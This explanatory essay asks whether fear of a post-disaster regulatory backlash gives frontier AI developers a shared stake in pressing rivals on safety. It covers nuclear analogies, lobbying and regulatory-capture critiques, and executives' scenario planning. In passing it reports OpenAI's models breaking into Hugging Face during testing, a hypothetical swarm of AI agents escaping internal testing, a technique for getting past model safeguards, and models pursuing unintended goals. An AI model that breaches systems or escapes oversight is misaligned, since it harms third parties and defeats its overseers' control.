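# Fear of industry-wide regulation as a shared stake for AI developers

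## The claim that one company's disaster would bring restrictions on all

Some leaders of AI companies believe that a disaster caused by one company's AI would lead governments to restrict every company that builds it. The usual comparison is with nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Orders for new reactors in the United States had slumped some years earlier, but in the popular account the accident ended them, even for utilities that had done nothing wrong. An article in Just Security, which the think tank CNAS (2025) also published, links Three Mile Island with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide, and reports that after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants than before.

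If AI went the same way, every developer would have a shared stake in safety, because a disaster at any one of them would bring a backlash against them all. A backlash here means restrictions that governments impose because an accident or a misuse has angered or alarmed the public. A company that expects this has a selfish reason to care how safely its rivals work, and perhaps to do something about it. Nuclear operators did so in 1979, when they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which they have inspected one another ever since. It is much less clear that AI developers have pressed one another for this reason, rather than just mentioning the backlash to governments and the public.

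The claim concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three have published voluntary safety frameworks that describe how they will test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what they will do if they find them. Each company writes its own framework and can change it. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on frontier AI safety.

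### Five steps that can each fail

Spelled out, the claim has five steps:

1. A disaster happens at one company, through an accident or through misuse of its AI.
2. The public and politicians react strongly.
3. Governments restrict companies that were not at fault.
4. Developers see this coming.
5. They therefore press one another to work more safely.

The numbering is slightly misleading about the order of events. Foresight and pressure have to come before the disaster to be of any use, so if the claim is right about developers, both should already be visible. Developers only have to think the disaster, the reaction and the spread of restrictions to other companies (the spillover) are likely enough to justify spending money. The probabilities of these three steps multiply, so a developer who gave each even odds would put the chance of all three at one in eight.

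For one company's disaster to bring restrictions on all, it has to be large, and people have to know which company caused it. In June 2022, a pseudonymous writer, lc (2022), defended the claim in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In the comments, lc described the sort of disaster that would lead to restrictions. A large technology company releases an AI agent, people install it in infrastructure and military equipment, and a group of these agents openly defects and kills large numbers of people, with everyone aware of who sold them. Donald Hobson replied with a scenario in which the cause is harder to establish. A nuclear warhead goes off in a city, and some experts blame an AI that hacked the control systems, while others blame human hackers, terrorists or an accident. A year later, there is a fairly convincing case that an AI did it, but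 nobody can tell which one, and the story is no longer news.

Hobson's version seems closer to real misuse. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, describes a campaign against South Korean financial companies in which the attacker allegedly used tools from Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal data on tens of thousands of bank customers. The attacker then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. It is unclear which company's disaster that would be. The executives Curi writes about expect something bigger and more visible, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios in October 2026 that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it rehearses such scenarios but does not treat them as inevitable.

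lc argues that politicians would react to a disaster at a big technology company because, as with a meltdown, the public could blame a culprit and an industry. A pandemic is a natural event, and the public has only dull institutional failures to be angry about. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said of Congress in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." His remark implies that a shock is necessary, but not that any particular shock would be sufficient. Another commenter on lc's post, Bucky, agreed that a large AI disaster would bring strong regulation but thought a small one would not, and small ones are more likely because weaker systems can cause them. The executives in Curi's report assume that Democrats would try to shut AI down quickly, but expect them to be hindered by a Congress that barely understands the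 technology and an economy that now relies heavily on building AI infrastructure.

People usually cite nuclear power to support the claim that one company's disaster would bring restrictions on all. But a government can also restrict only the company at fault. In June 2026 the US government briefly put export controls on two of Anthropic's models and on no other company's. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* quotes two critics, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who objected that such unexplained orders hang a "Sword of Damocles over every lab's head" and would make companies slow to release new models. If they are right, restrictions on one company can affect the others even without a new rule.

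The restrictions might also not fall on every company. Commenters under lc's post pointed out two differences from nuclear power. TekhneMakre wrote that a detector can find uranium, whereas anyone can order the chips that AI runs on, and code can be copied freely. burmesetheater argued that the real pressure had been against military uses of nuclear power, which seem to have escaped serious regulation anyway. The AI equivalent would be a ban on the public buying those chips while the big laboratories carried on. Such a ban would restrict nearly everyone except the frontier developers, so their shared stake would mostly disappear.

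A technology can also collapse without government intervention. *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'* (Sample, 2026) reports an interview in which Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, warned of a "Hindenburg-style disaster". The Hindenburg was the German airship that burned in 1937, and Wooldridge's point was that the public lost interest in airships afterwards. A similar loss of demand would hurt every AI company, but a company that feared it would focus more on its customers than on Congress.

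There is fairly good evidence that developers expect a backlash. Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* relays reporting by The Economist that industry leaders fear a catastrophe that would turn the public against AI. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) describes laboratories that worry about losing control of the politics after seeing how fast opinion could turn against data centres. That hostility arose without a disaster, which slightly weakens the claim, because developers gain less by preventing a rival's accident if restrictions are coming anyway.

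Pressure on rivals looks like the weakest step. A company that foresees a backlash has easier options than confronting another company over its safety practices. It can free ride, leaving others to do the prevention work that it will benefit from anyway, or it can prepare its lobbying. The planning Curi describes is mainly an effort to educate members of Congress. The executives know that regulation cannot pass now, and they want to shape what politicians turn to after the first catastrophe. Curi reports no attempt to change how another laboratory works. Its absence from one news story is weak evidence, but this is the kind of story where such an attempt might have appeared.

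Peer pressure, meaning action by one developer or its staff to make another work more safely, supports the claim only if fear of restrictions plays a part, and it can also have nothing to do with backlash. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The pressure there comes from competition for talent, and customers and the media sometimes exert it too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports AI leaders urging both governments and rivals to accept restraint because, they say, they might lose control of what they are building.

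### Prediction, motive and argument

When an executive says that one bad accident would sink the whole industry, the statement may be a prediction about politics, the executive's real motive for doing something expensive, or an attempt to persuade listeners. It can be all three at once, but evidence for one is little evidence for the others.

The prediction can be tested by examining whether governments, after accidents in AI and other industries, restricted companies that were not at fault more than they would have otherwise. It is hard to tell what they would have done otherwise, since legislators were writing AI rules before any large accident. Executives' beliefs are irrelevant to this test, and the prediction could be accurate even if no developer acted on it.

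Showing that fear of restrictions motivates a developer requires evidence that it made a sacrifice to make a rival safer, such as spending money, giving up some of its lead, sharing something valuable or starting a quarrel. Something, such as an internal memo or the timing, would also have to tie the decision to that fear. Speeches are weak evidence because they require little sacrifice. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, applies a similar test to Amodei, describing him as very concerned about the harms of AI and yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", its first sale of shares to the public. The criticism is fair, though Anthropic has made other sacrifices. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that it pushed back its release schedule and delayed pre-training (the first large stage of building a model) by six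 weeks for its next model. Neither fact is strong evidence about a shared stake, because both concern Anthropic's willingness to restrain itself over worries about the models, not its willingness to give something up for a rival's safety.

Judging this argument requires knowing whom the speaker is addressing and what the speaker wants from them. In October 2024 Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* warned that delay could end in "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation", and urged governments to act within eighteen months. The article in Just Security used the nuclear comparison to defend the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body that faced cuts. Both addressed governments, and neither used the warning as a reason for one laboratory to do something about another.

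The warning may still be sincere, and someone who stands to gain from a rule can be right about what would happen without it. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that Amodei's call for regulation that June seemed like a market leader trying to freeze the market, but admitted that this was difficult to prove, as it usually is from speeches alone.

Several of these companies now ask for binding rules, so their fear must be of crude rules that politicians write in a hurry, rather than of restrictions in general. Anthropic's 2024 wording suggests the same.

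### Two uses of "Three Mile Island for AI"

People use the phrase "Three Mile Island for AI" to mean nearly opposite things. Some use it to warn the industry and its supporters how much they could lose. The article in Just Security uses it this way, treating the decline of nuclear power as a waste and a similar decline in AI as something to avoid.

The other use of the claim is closer to a hope. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, recall that some AI security experts thought only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would create enough public pressure to make policymakers act. They wrote in July 2026, just after OpenAI's models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, and asked whether this was that event. Similarly, in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell recounts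 a private conversation in which the head of an AI company called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it "would get governments to regulate". The story is weak evidence because it is second-hand and Russell did not name the executive.

Both camps predict the same political response but disagree about whether it would be bad. The disagreement matters because an executive who sees regulation after a disaster as the best available outcome has many reasons to prevent a rival's accident, starting with the harm to victims, but fear of regulation is hardly one of them.

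Three Mile Island did not conclusively kill anyone, as *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* points out, so it suggests that an accident can have a large political effect while doing little harm to people. If Bucky is right that small AI accidents won't move governments, AI would not follow that pattern. Even a strong reaction might not make AI much safer. Rob Bensinger, also replying to lc, did not expect a "warning shot" to turn a civilisation that was failing badly at AI safety into one that handled it reasonably well, and thought it plausible that one could even speed up the arrival of powerful AI. Jackson Wagner expected the most advanced projects to be shut down and others to start up later, perhaps abroad or in secret.

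### US law in December 2026

How much developers have to fear from new restrictions depends partly on how many they already face, and in the United States they face few.

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed what Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls transparency legislation. Such laws are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and the tests they run on their models, and report critical safety incidents. Anthropic supported all three. All three passed before the Hugging Face break-in, which shows that rules covering many developers can arrive without a disaster at one of them.

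At the federal level, President Trump rescinded a 2023 order by President Biden that had required frontier developers to share safety-testing information with the government. In early June 2026, Trump issued a new order. According to Kahn and Forlini, it sets up a classified process for evaluating what frontier models can do in cyberattacks and invites developers to give the government access to their models 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing. In practice, officials have pressed developers harder than the order does. Besides the export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI said the government asked it to hold back the initial release of GPT-5.6 Sol.

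On 29 September the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to "self-police", as VandeHei and Allen put it. Two months later Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments and independent audits, and suggested letting the government block a model's training or release. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan regulatory capture, in which a regulated company shapes rules for its own benefit. As of early December 2026 Congress had passed no binding safety statute for frontier AI. Ordinary negligence law still applies, and a court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care may consider the industry's voluntary standards.

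## The view that fear of backlash gives rivals a reason to press one another on safety

The fullest version of this case comes from outside the AI companies. In October 2026, Bhardwaj wrote in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that the largest AI firms increasingly see themselves as "hostages of one another". This is partly because the others feel they have to follow if one company cuts corners, and partly because they share a stake in avoiding a backlash. Bhardwaj expects an AI incident to do large-scale harm sooner or later, for instance by shutting down a power grid, and thinks the companies should regulate themselves, on the model of the nuclear industry, before they lose credibility and face legal consequences.

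### Why a disaster at one company might cost the others

Peer pressure is practical only if there are few companies. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta signed a joint letter in June 2026 about the risk of AI-derived bioweapons. Those five are most of the Western companies at the frontier. A group that small can monitor its members in a way that thousands of companies couldn't, and each company would bear a noticeable part of any loss to the industry. Their leaders don't have to be friends to press one another on safety. At a summit in Delhi that February, India's prime minister encouraged the AI leaders on stage to hold hands, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who were standing side by side, refused.

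The problem is that anyone can download some of the best models. *Accelerate like hell* (2026), the briefing in The Economist that describes the Delhi scene, notes that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot give their models away to anyone with the hardware to run them. Once a model is on someone else's computer, its developer can't monitor the conversations or step in. If one of those models caused the disaster, the five Western companies could have done little to prevent it, but they might still face the backlash.

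The public would also have to blame AI in general and not just the company at fault. Opinion on data centres suggests that it might. Fortune (2026) reports that at least 71 percent of respondents in polls by Gallup and by The Economist and YouGov opposed having a data centre nearby, more than oppose a nuclear plant. They object to data centres regardless of which company owns them. But people can tell AI companies apart when they have a reason to. In February 2026, President Trump attacked Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models without limits. Within a day, its chatbot Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. If people can take sides in a dispute like that, some of them could probably tell which company was to blame for an accident.

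Even experts might struggle to say that the other companies' models were safe. In February 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, published a technique for getting past a model's safeguards that worked on systems from both Anthropic and OpenAI. If a weakness like that led to a disaster, a regulator would have a good reason to restrict companies that had done nothing wrong, because their models might well have the same weakness. This is a better argument for spillover than public ignorance, since it doesn't depend on anyone being confused.

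AI developers also have a lot of money at stake. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reported that analysts expected AI capital spending in the United States to pass $600 billion that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's filing for prospective shareholders, put the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. A developer can't easily recover that money if new rules stop it from releasing models, so it has more to lose from a backlash than a company that could sell its assets and move into another business.

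But big investments also make caution expensive. *The squabble between America's government and Anthropic*, an Economist editorial from the same week as the briefing, argues that developers have spent so much on computing power that they have to rush to earn the money back. A company in that position may be reluctant to slow down even though it has good reason to fear a backlash. It might prefer that its rivals slow down, but they also need to recover their investments.

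A disaster at one company could also hurt the others even if no new rules followed. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cost more than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. The warning was about Anthropic's own exposure, but insurers who had just paid for a catastrophe at one developer would presumably charge the next one a lot more or refuse to cover it.

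### Leaders who fear a disaster or bad rules

The weakest version of this view is that a disaster would hurt the whole industry. A stronger version is that the disaster would bring bad rules, and the strongest is that companies should therefore restrain one another. Only an executive who holds the strongest version has a reason to do anything about a rival.

The best-known report that AI leaders fear a disaster is a single sentence in a piece from early March 2026. *Accelerate like hell* reported that AI bosses privately fret about a "Chernobyl moment", meaning a deadly or ruinous disaster in which AI is implicated. The piece names no executive, and the sentence doesn't mention new rules or the industry's reputation. Tangermann's summary in Futurism added the idea that AI would become "publicly toxic". The executives may have been thinking of their companies or of the victims.

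Other private conversations suggest that AI leaders worry about the people AI could harm. Axios reporters privately asked almost every AI leader which AI risk worried them most, and nearly all of them named a pathogen that spreads too quickly to stop. This is weak evidence against a fear of backlash, because the question was about the dangers of AI and hardly invited anyone to mention Congress. But the leaders could still have answered that one bad accident would finish the industry.

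When leaders worry about public opinion, they are often responding to something other than an accident. Fortune cites reporting by Politico that some technology leaders privately feared a "lasting political crisis" over data centres, stretching into 2028. In one survey, 77 percent of people were worried about their electricity rates. In August 2026 Altman said that the industry's leaders had done a poor job of explaining AI's benefits, as the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has 'not done a very good job'* reported. A company that sees the problem this way will want better publicity or cheaper power, neither of which requires a rival to test its models more carefully.

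Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor, made the bluntest prediction that a disaster would ruin the whole industry when he compared AI with the Hindenburg in February 2026. Tangermann quotes him describing airships after the fire as "a dead technology from that point on". The comparison may be right, but Wooldridge is an academic with no frontier developer to protect, so it is not evidence of what the developers themselves believe.

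Anthropic's October 2024 warning about "knee-jerk regulation" is still the clearest statement of the fear of bad rules, though Anthropic didn't specify the disaster that would prompt them. In the same document, it urged every developer to adopt something like its own voluntary safety framework, but it didn't connect this to that fear. Its stated reason was that such frameworks are an efficient way to deal with serious risks. It also suggested that governments could start a "race to the top" by comparing companies' frameworks and holding the weak ones to account, which would leave governments, rather than rival developers, to press companies on safety.

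The unnamed chief executive in Stuart Russell's story hoped that a disaster would bring regulation, which is the opposite of what this view predicts. In the same February 2026 interview with NDTV, Russell said that pretty much all the leading chief executives admit to an enormous risk and say in private that they wish they could stop. Bove reports that Russell told the news agency AFP that same month that each of them wants to "disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake them and investors would throw them out.

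Russell's claim that investors would sack a chief executive for slowing down is hard to reconcile with the idea of a shared stake. Investors would lose a great deal in a backlash, and some own shares in more than one developer, so they ought to be the first to want caution everywhere. If Russell is right, they either don't expect a backlash or don't think one company's caution would prevent it. The second belief would be reasonable, but if one company's caution isn't enough, somebody should be pressing the others to be cautious too, and Russell doesn't describe anyone doing that.

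When AI leaders compare AI with nuclear technology, they mostly treat the latter as a model of oversight, a model of engineering or a weapon, rather than as an industry that a backlash destroyed. In Business Post's *‘No-one wants to destroy the world’*, Altman cited the United Nations nuclear watchdog as an example of countries coming together to oversee a dangerous technology. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the most powerful systems might come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", a line that Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* quotes to attack. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI, wanted AI companies to copy the layers of safeguards in nuclear plants and aviation, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. The people who cite Three Mile Island as the accident that stopped an industry are think-tank writers and forum commenters.

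Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares AI to the oil industry. In CEO Interviews' transcript, he says society responded to the oil barons with rules that "gave people confidence in oil", and he expects the same to happen with AI. This is almost the reverse of the fear of backlash, since the rules come first and public trust follows. An executive who believed this would want regulation before an accident, and might see little need to press rivals privately.

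The word "backlash" can be misleading. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei used it for what he called an inevitable reaction against sensational talk about AI risk in 2023 and 2024. That reaction left politicians more interested in AI's opportunities than in its dangers.

### Calls for mutual restraint

By late 2026 several leaders were saying that AI companies should restrain one another, or that somebody should restrain them all. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that Anthropic suggested in June that the world might benefit from slower development, provided that its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce the agreement. In *We need to stop AI developing without humans, says Anthropic co-founder*, Islam and Hays reported that Clark told the BBC the industry has a gas pedal and no brake pedal. In September Jakub Pachocki,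 OpenAI's chief scientist, called racing ahead at all costs "absurd" given the stakes, Axios reported. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day, either December 1 or 2.

Anthropic's reason was to give societies time to deal with AI's "immense implications". Clark worried that AI could soon develop without human input, and the others mainly feared losing control of what they were building. No one argues in these dozen or so statements, from October 2024 to December 2026, that companies should restrain one another because a disaster at one would bring restrictions on all. The sample is small and leans towards Anthropic. It includes nothing from Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and only signatures on the bioweapons letter from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, so a leader may well have made the argument elsewhere. But if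 it were a common reason for action, it would probably appear at least once among these warnings.

A defender could reply that the leaders have no need to mention backlash. Extinction is a bigger worry than licensing, so an executive who fears both will talk about extinction. This is plausible, but it makes the fear of backlash hard to detect, because anything a company does to make a rival safer could be motivated by the fear of extinction instead.

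In February 2026 Anthropic loosened a policy against releasing potentially dangerous models. According to *Accelerate like hell*, it now promised only not to be the first company to sell such systems, because it saw no point in restraining itself alone. Someone who expects one company's disaster to hurt everyone should agree that restraint by a single company is poor protection, but would then press the others to hold back too. Anthropic instead relaxed its own rule, which is what a company does if it thinks its rivals would carry on whatever it did. *Artificially incautious*, published in The Economist in July 2025, reported that the laboratories held this view. By October 2026, in Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic was prepared to let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for anyone else, but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

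Pressing rivals on safety can also hurt a developer's business. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its views on safety could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The risk is that a government will punish a company for being too cautious, which was a realistic concern after the dispute with the Pentagon. A developer that publicly criticised a rival's safety practices would increase that risk.

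A company that depends heavily on the industry's reputation can also respond by denying that there is a problem. Nvidia sells chips to many of the developers, so restrictions on all of them would hurt it badly. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed the worries as "made up" while figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were calling for outside governance in September 2026.

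### Whether AI is too useful to halt

An obvious objection is that governments could no longer stop AI if they wanted to, because too much of the economy and the government itself depend on it. Trump's message ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately also threatened to force the company to co-operate for another six months. Until late February 2026 Anthropic was the only AI laboratory whose models the Pentagon had cleared for classified data, and the American military was using them in its attacks on Iran while officials threatened to blacklist the company. It is hard to imagine Congress giving up every AI supplier when a president furious with one of them still needed it for six months.

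Wooldridge's airship comparison is a poor guide for the same reason. Aeroplanes were about to take over the airships' routes anyway, so passengers gave up very little when they stopped flying in airships, whereas no technology is about to replace AI.

The reply is that restrictions can badly hurt developers without halting AI development. The export controls of June 2026 fell far short of a ban on AI. But Anthropic took the two affected models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline because the rule also covered its foreign staff, according to AInauten's *Will it take a ‘Chernobyl-scale disaster’ for us to regulate AI?*, a summary of a column by Russell. David Linthicum, an analyst who spoke to Fortune (2026) at the time, expected the government and the company to reconcile within 48 hours and clash again six weeks later. He thought that this way of regulating had a "chilling effect" on research.

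A licensing delay could be expensive. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion by Mowshowitz's figures, about 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. If a licensing queue had held revenue at the earlier level, the company would have taken in about $5 billion less over the three months. This rough estimate is probably too high, since customers would have kept buying more of the existing models. But the company would still have had to meet its commitments to pay for computing, and a system that took three months to license each new model would cause such losses repeatedly.

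So AI companies do have something to fear, but it is less clear that they have enough to fear, because a delay that applies to everyone is much easier to bear than one that applies to a single company. A developer that has to wait loses largely its place in the race, and it keeps that place if its rivals have to wait too. Several of these companies have asked for a delay of that kind. They should be more afraid of a restriction that falls on one company alone, as the export controls fell on Anthropic, or one that binds American companies and leaves Chinese ones free. Fear of being singled out gives a company good reason to look after its own safety record, but not a rival's.

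## The view that the warning serves lobbying more than safety

Even if fear of a backlash gives developers little reason to work on a rival's safety, it could still help them lobby in Washington. Some critics think the companies' warnings are insincere, or at least convenient, because frightening talk advertises their products as powerful and helps them win rules that smaller companies can't afford to follow. Others accept that the fear is sincere but think it leads executives to lobby Congress rather than work with one another. Developers have a reason to prevent a disaster at a rival only if they are really afraid, and in that case they may be failing to act on it.

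### Warnings as advertising and as a barrier to entry

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). He blamed the company above all others for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups, and he repeated the charge in August 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the charge is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to persuade the government to adopt strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, and that these rules then eliminate start-ups and open-source models.

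The economic argument is that compliance costs aren't much lower for small companies. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* made this argument after Amodei told 60 Minutes that he favoured "responsible and thoughtful regulation", which the magazine thought would benefit only Anthropic and other rich incumbents. Eric Miller, writing in the Washington Examiner, added that a ten-person start-up can't staff a complex compliance regime. A hypothetical compliance cost of $10 million a year would ruin a company with revenue of $5 million, but Anthropic took in that much roughly every hour and a half in the third quarter of 2026.

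Reason also argues that Amodei exaggerates. It quotes Robert Atkinson, who heads a technology think tank, as saying that the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs over five years would equal about six weeks of normal turnover in the labour market. Atkinson may be right, but his argument is only about jobs, and Amodei's warning about cyberattacks could still be correct.

AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making in Europe, makes a different complaint. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives draw attention to enormous future harms instead of casting doubt on present ones. In early 2023 European politicians were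 negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination and deepfakes. Some executives, including Elon Musk, then called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the industry's warning about extinction and praising its voluntary rules, and a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

The sequence is suggestive, but a politician could have wanted a weaker Act for other reasons, such as helping European companies compete. Kayser-Bril doubts that there was a secret plan, and thinks the executives more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it. He also points out that the nuclear industry always played down its risks. If so, AI companies' habit of talking about catastrophe is new, and we can't learn much from the nuclear precedent about what they gain from it.

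These critics are mostly attacking warnings about extinction or mass unemployment. The warning that one company's disaster would bring restrictions on every company would make a poor advertisement, because investors would learn from it that a competitor's mistake could stop the company from selling its product. It is more useful in lobbying, where it gives politicians a reason to adopt a company's preferred rules before a disaster happens.

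Even talk of extinction seems unlikely to work as advertising. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people thought this was either a communications disaster or calculated fear marketing. A communications disaster seems more likely, since few companies advertise a product by saying they have no plan for controlling it.

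Warnings may still help with investors. Fortune (2026) suggested in April that executives' statements about AI transforming work might help justify some companies' valuations. But the article also blamed the statements for part of the backlash against AI, and cited an NBC News poll in which 26 percent of American voters viewed AI positively and 46 percent negatively. Because of that backlash, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked industry leaders to tone the warnings down. This is fairly close to what the idea of a shared stake predicts, since someone at one developer was pressing the others out of concern about public opinion, although he was asking them to change how they talked about AI rather than to build it more safely.

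The public's suspicion of the companies isn't good evidence of insincerity either, because an honest executive would get the same reaction. Axios noted in September that almost every version of the companies' pitch sounds suspicious. People told that AI will transform their lives look at their chatbot and wonder what the fuss is about, and those told that it will soon be much more powerful ask why the companies are racing to build it.

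### Rules that bind the companies asking for them

The companies' best answer is that they have supported rules that apply to themselves and exempt small competitors. A week after Sacks's accusation, Amodei pointed out in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that California's SB 53 affects only companies with revenue above $500 million, as The Decoder reported. Anthropic was then the only major AI company to back the bill openly. Amodei had also told KQED that Anthropic didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

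A revenue threshold addresses the complaint about ten-person start-ups fairly well. It helps less for a company just above the threshold, which would spend 2 percent of its revenue on the hypothetical $10 million compliance bill. It also doesn't help developers of open models if the rules require safeguards that only work while the developer controls the model. Some version of the capture charge therefore still holds, but it concerns the second tier of AI companies, not start-ups.

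OpenAI has made a similar case since September 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress to impose mandatory safety requirements on the few laboratories building the most capable systems and to exempt everyone "nowhere near the frontier". He also wanted developers to notify any organisation whose security their models breach during testing. That duty would be awkward for OpenAI because its own models had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

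But OpenAI's record is mixed. Lehane lists SB 53 among the laws the company has supported. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, though, describes how OpenAI sent a sheriff to the home of a non-profit advocate for the bill with a subpoena, as part of an inquiry into whether Musk was directing or influencing such non-profits. Platformer also reports that OpenAI lobbied the European Union to weaken the AI Act, and backed an Illinois bill that would have protected it from liability when its models cause serious harm, provided it published safety reports and did not cause the harm recklessly or intentionally.

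In March 2025 OpenAI had proposed a similar bargain to the federal government. Companies that voluntarily let a federal body review their models would get protection from liability and from state rules on frontier model security (Insurance Journal, 2025). OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint went further by making federal evaluations mandatory, but the evaluators could only recommend changes, not block a release, according to a summary in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The blueprint would still have overridden state laws on the same risks.

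The charge of regulatory capture is most convincing when a company asks for something in return, such as a liability shield. A law that only adds duties might still help big companies a little, but a liability shield helps them a lot and weakens one of the few existing reasons to prevent accidents.

Lehane wrote in September that a recent jump in AI capabilities had led OpenAI to support some California bills it had not endorsed before. His post appeared the day after Coxon's resignation, so public alarm may have contributed to the decision. But OpenAI probably needed more than a day to settle its position on four bills, and the Hugging Face break-in had already made the subject hard to avoid. Branch, a critic quoted in Common Dreams, was angrier about an open letter that AI companies had published in August asking the government to act urgently. Branch called it hypocrisy, saying that a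 threat serious enough to demand urgent government action also justified binding rules on the companies creating it. By September OpenAI was asking for such rules, at least officially.

### Executives planning for "the day after"

The planning that Curi reported in October 2026 is better evidence that the fear is sincere. Top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately preparing for the revolt that might follow a catastrophe. Many people in the industry expected such a catastrophe, probably a cyberattack, within a year. Large companies and the military routinely plan for scenarios, but Curi considered this case different because many top AI researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable. OpenAI denies treating its own scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

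The planners considered two ways unsafe AI could first cause serious harm. A swarm of AI agents might escape from a company's internal testing, or someone might find an unexpected way to misuse a model already on sale. In both cases they expected people to start assigning blame immediately. The harm would turn an already wary public further against President Trump, for his reluctance to regulate, and against Amodei and Altman by name, which gave the two executives personal as well as commercial reasons to worry.

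They also expected the Democrats to be divided. The party's toughest proposals included a ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development. A bill to require a kill switch on advanced AI had support from both parties and even some of the industry, but experts doubted that anyone could turn off every AI system. A Democratic aide reminded Curi that Washington had put partisanship aside during Covid and the 2008 financial crisis, which suggests that Congress could act faster than usual after a catastrophe.

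A cynic could call all this lobbying, since the executives' main response was to educate Congress. But people who didn't believe in the danger would have little reason to hold private exercises to prepare for it. Still, whoever described the exercises to Axios may have wanted Congress to hear about them.

Developers have less cynical reasons to concentrate on Washington. Pressing another frontier developer does nothing about freely downloadable models, and most cybersecurity professionals think the only defence against those is to use AI against rogue AI. Competition law is another obstacle. Kahn (2026) reports in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that in September Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown among frontier laboratories in democratic countries, and said some forms of coordination would need an antitrust exemption. A company that wants a binding agreement with its rivals may therefore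 have to ask the government first.

The companies have addressed their rivals as well as politicians. Altman told Fortune that same month that OpenAI favoured coordinating a slowdown with its rivals, including Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX, and hinted that talks were already under way. In his September post, Lehane invited other laboratories to agree standards for monitoring their models, "with or without government support". He said this was because models might pursue goals their developers never intended, and didn't mention restrictions that might follow an accident.

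### What Amodei, Altman and Hassabis proposed

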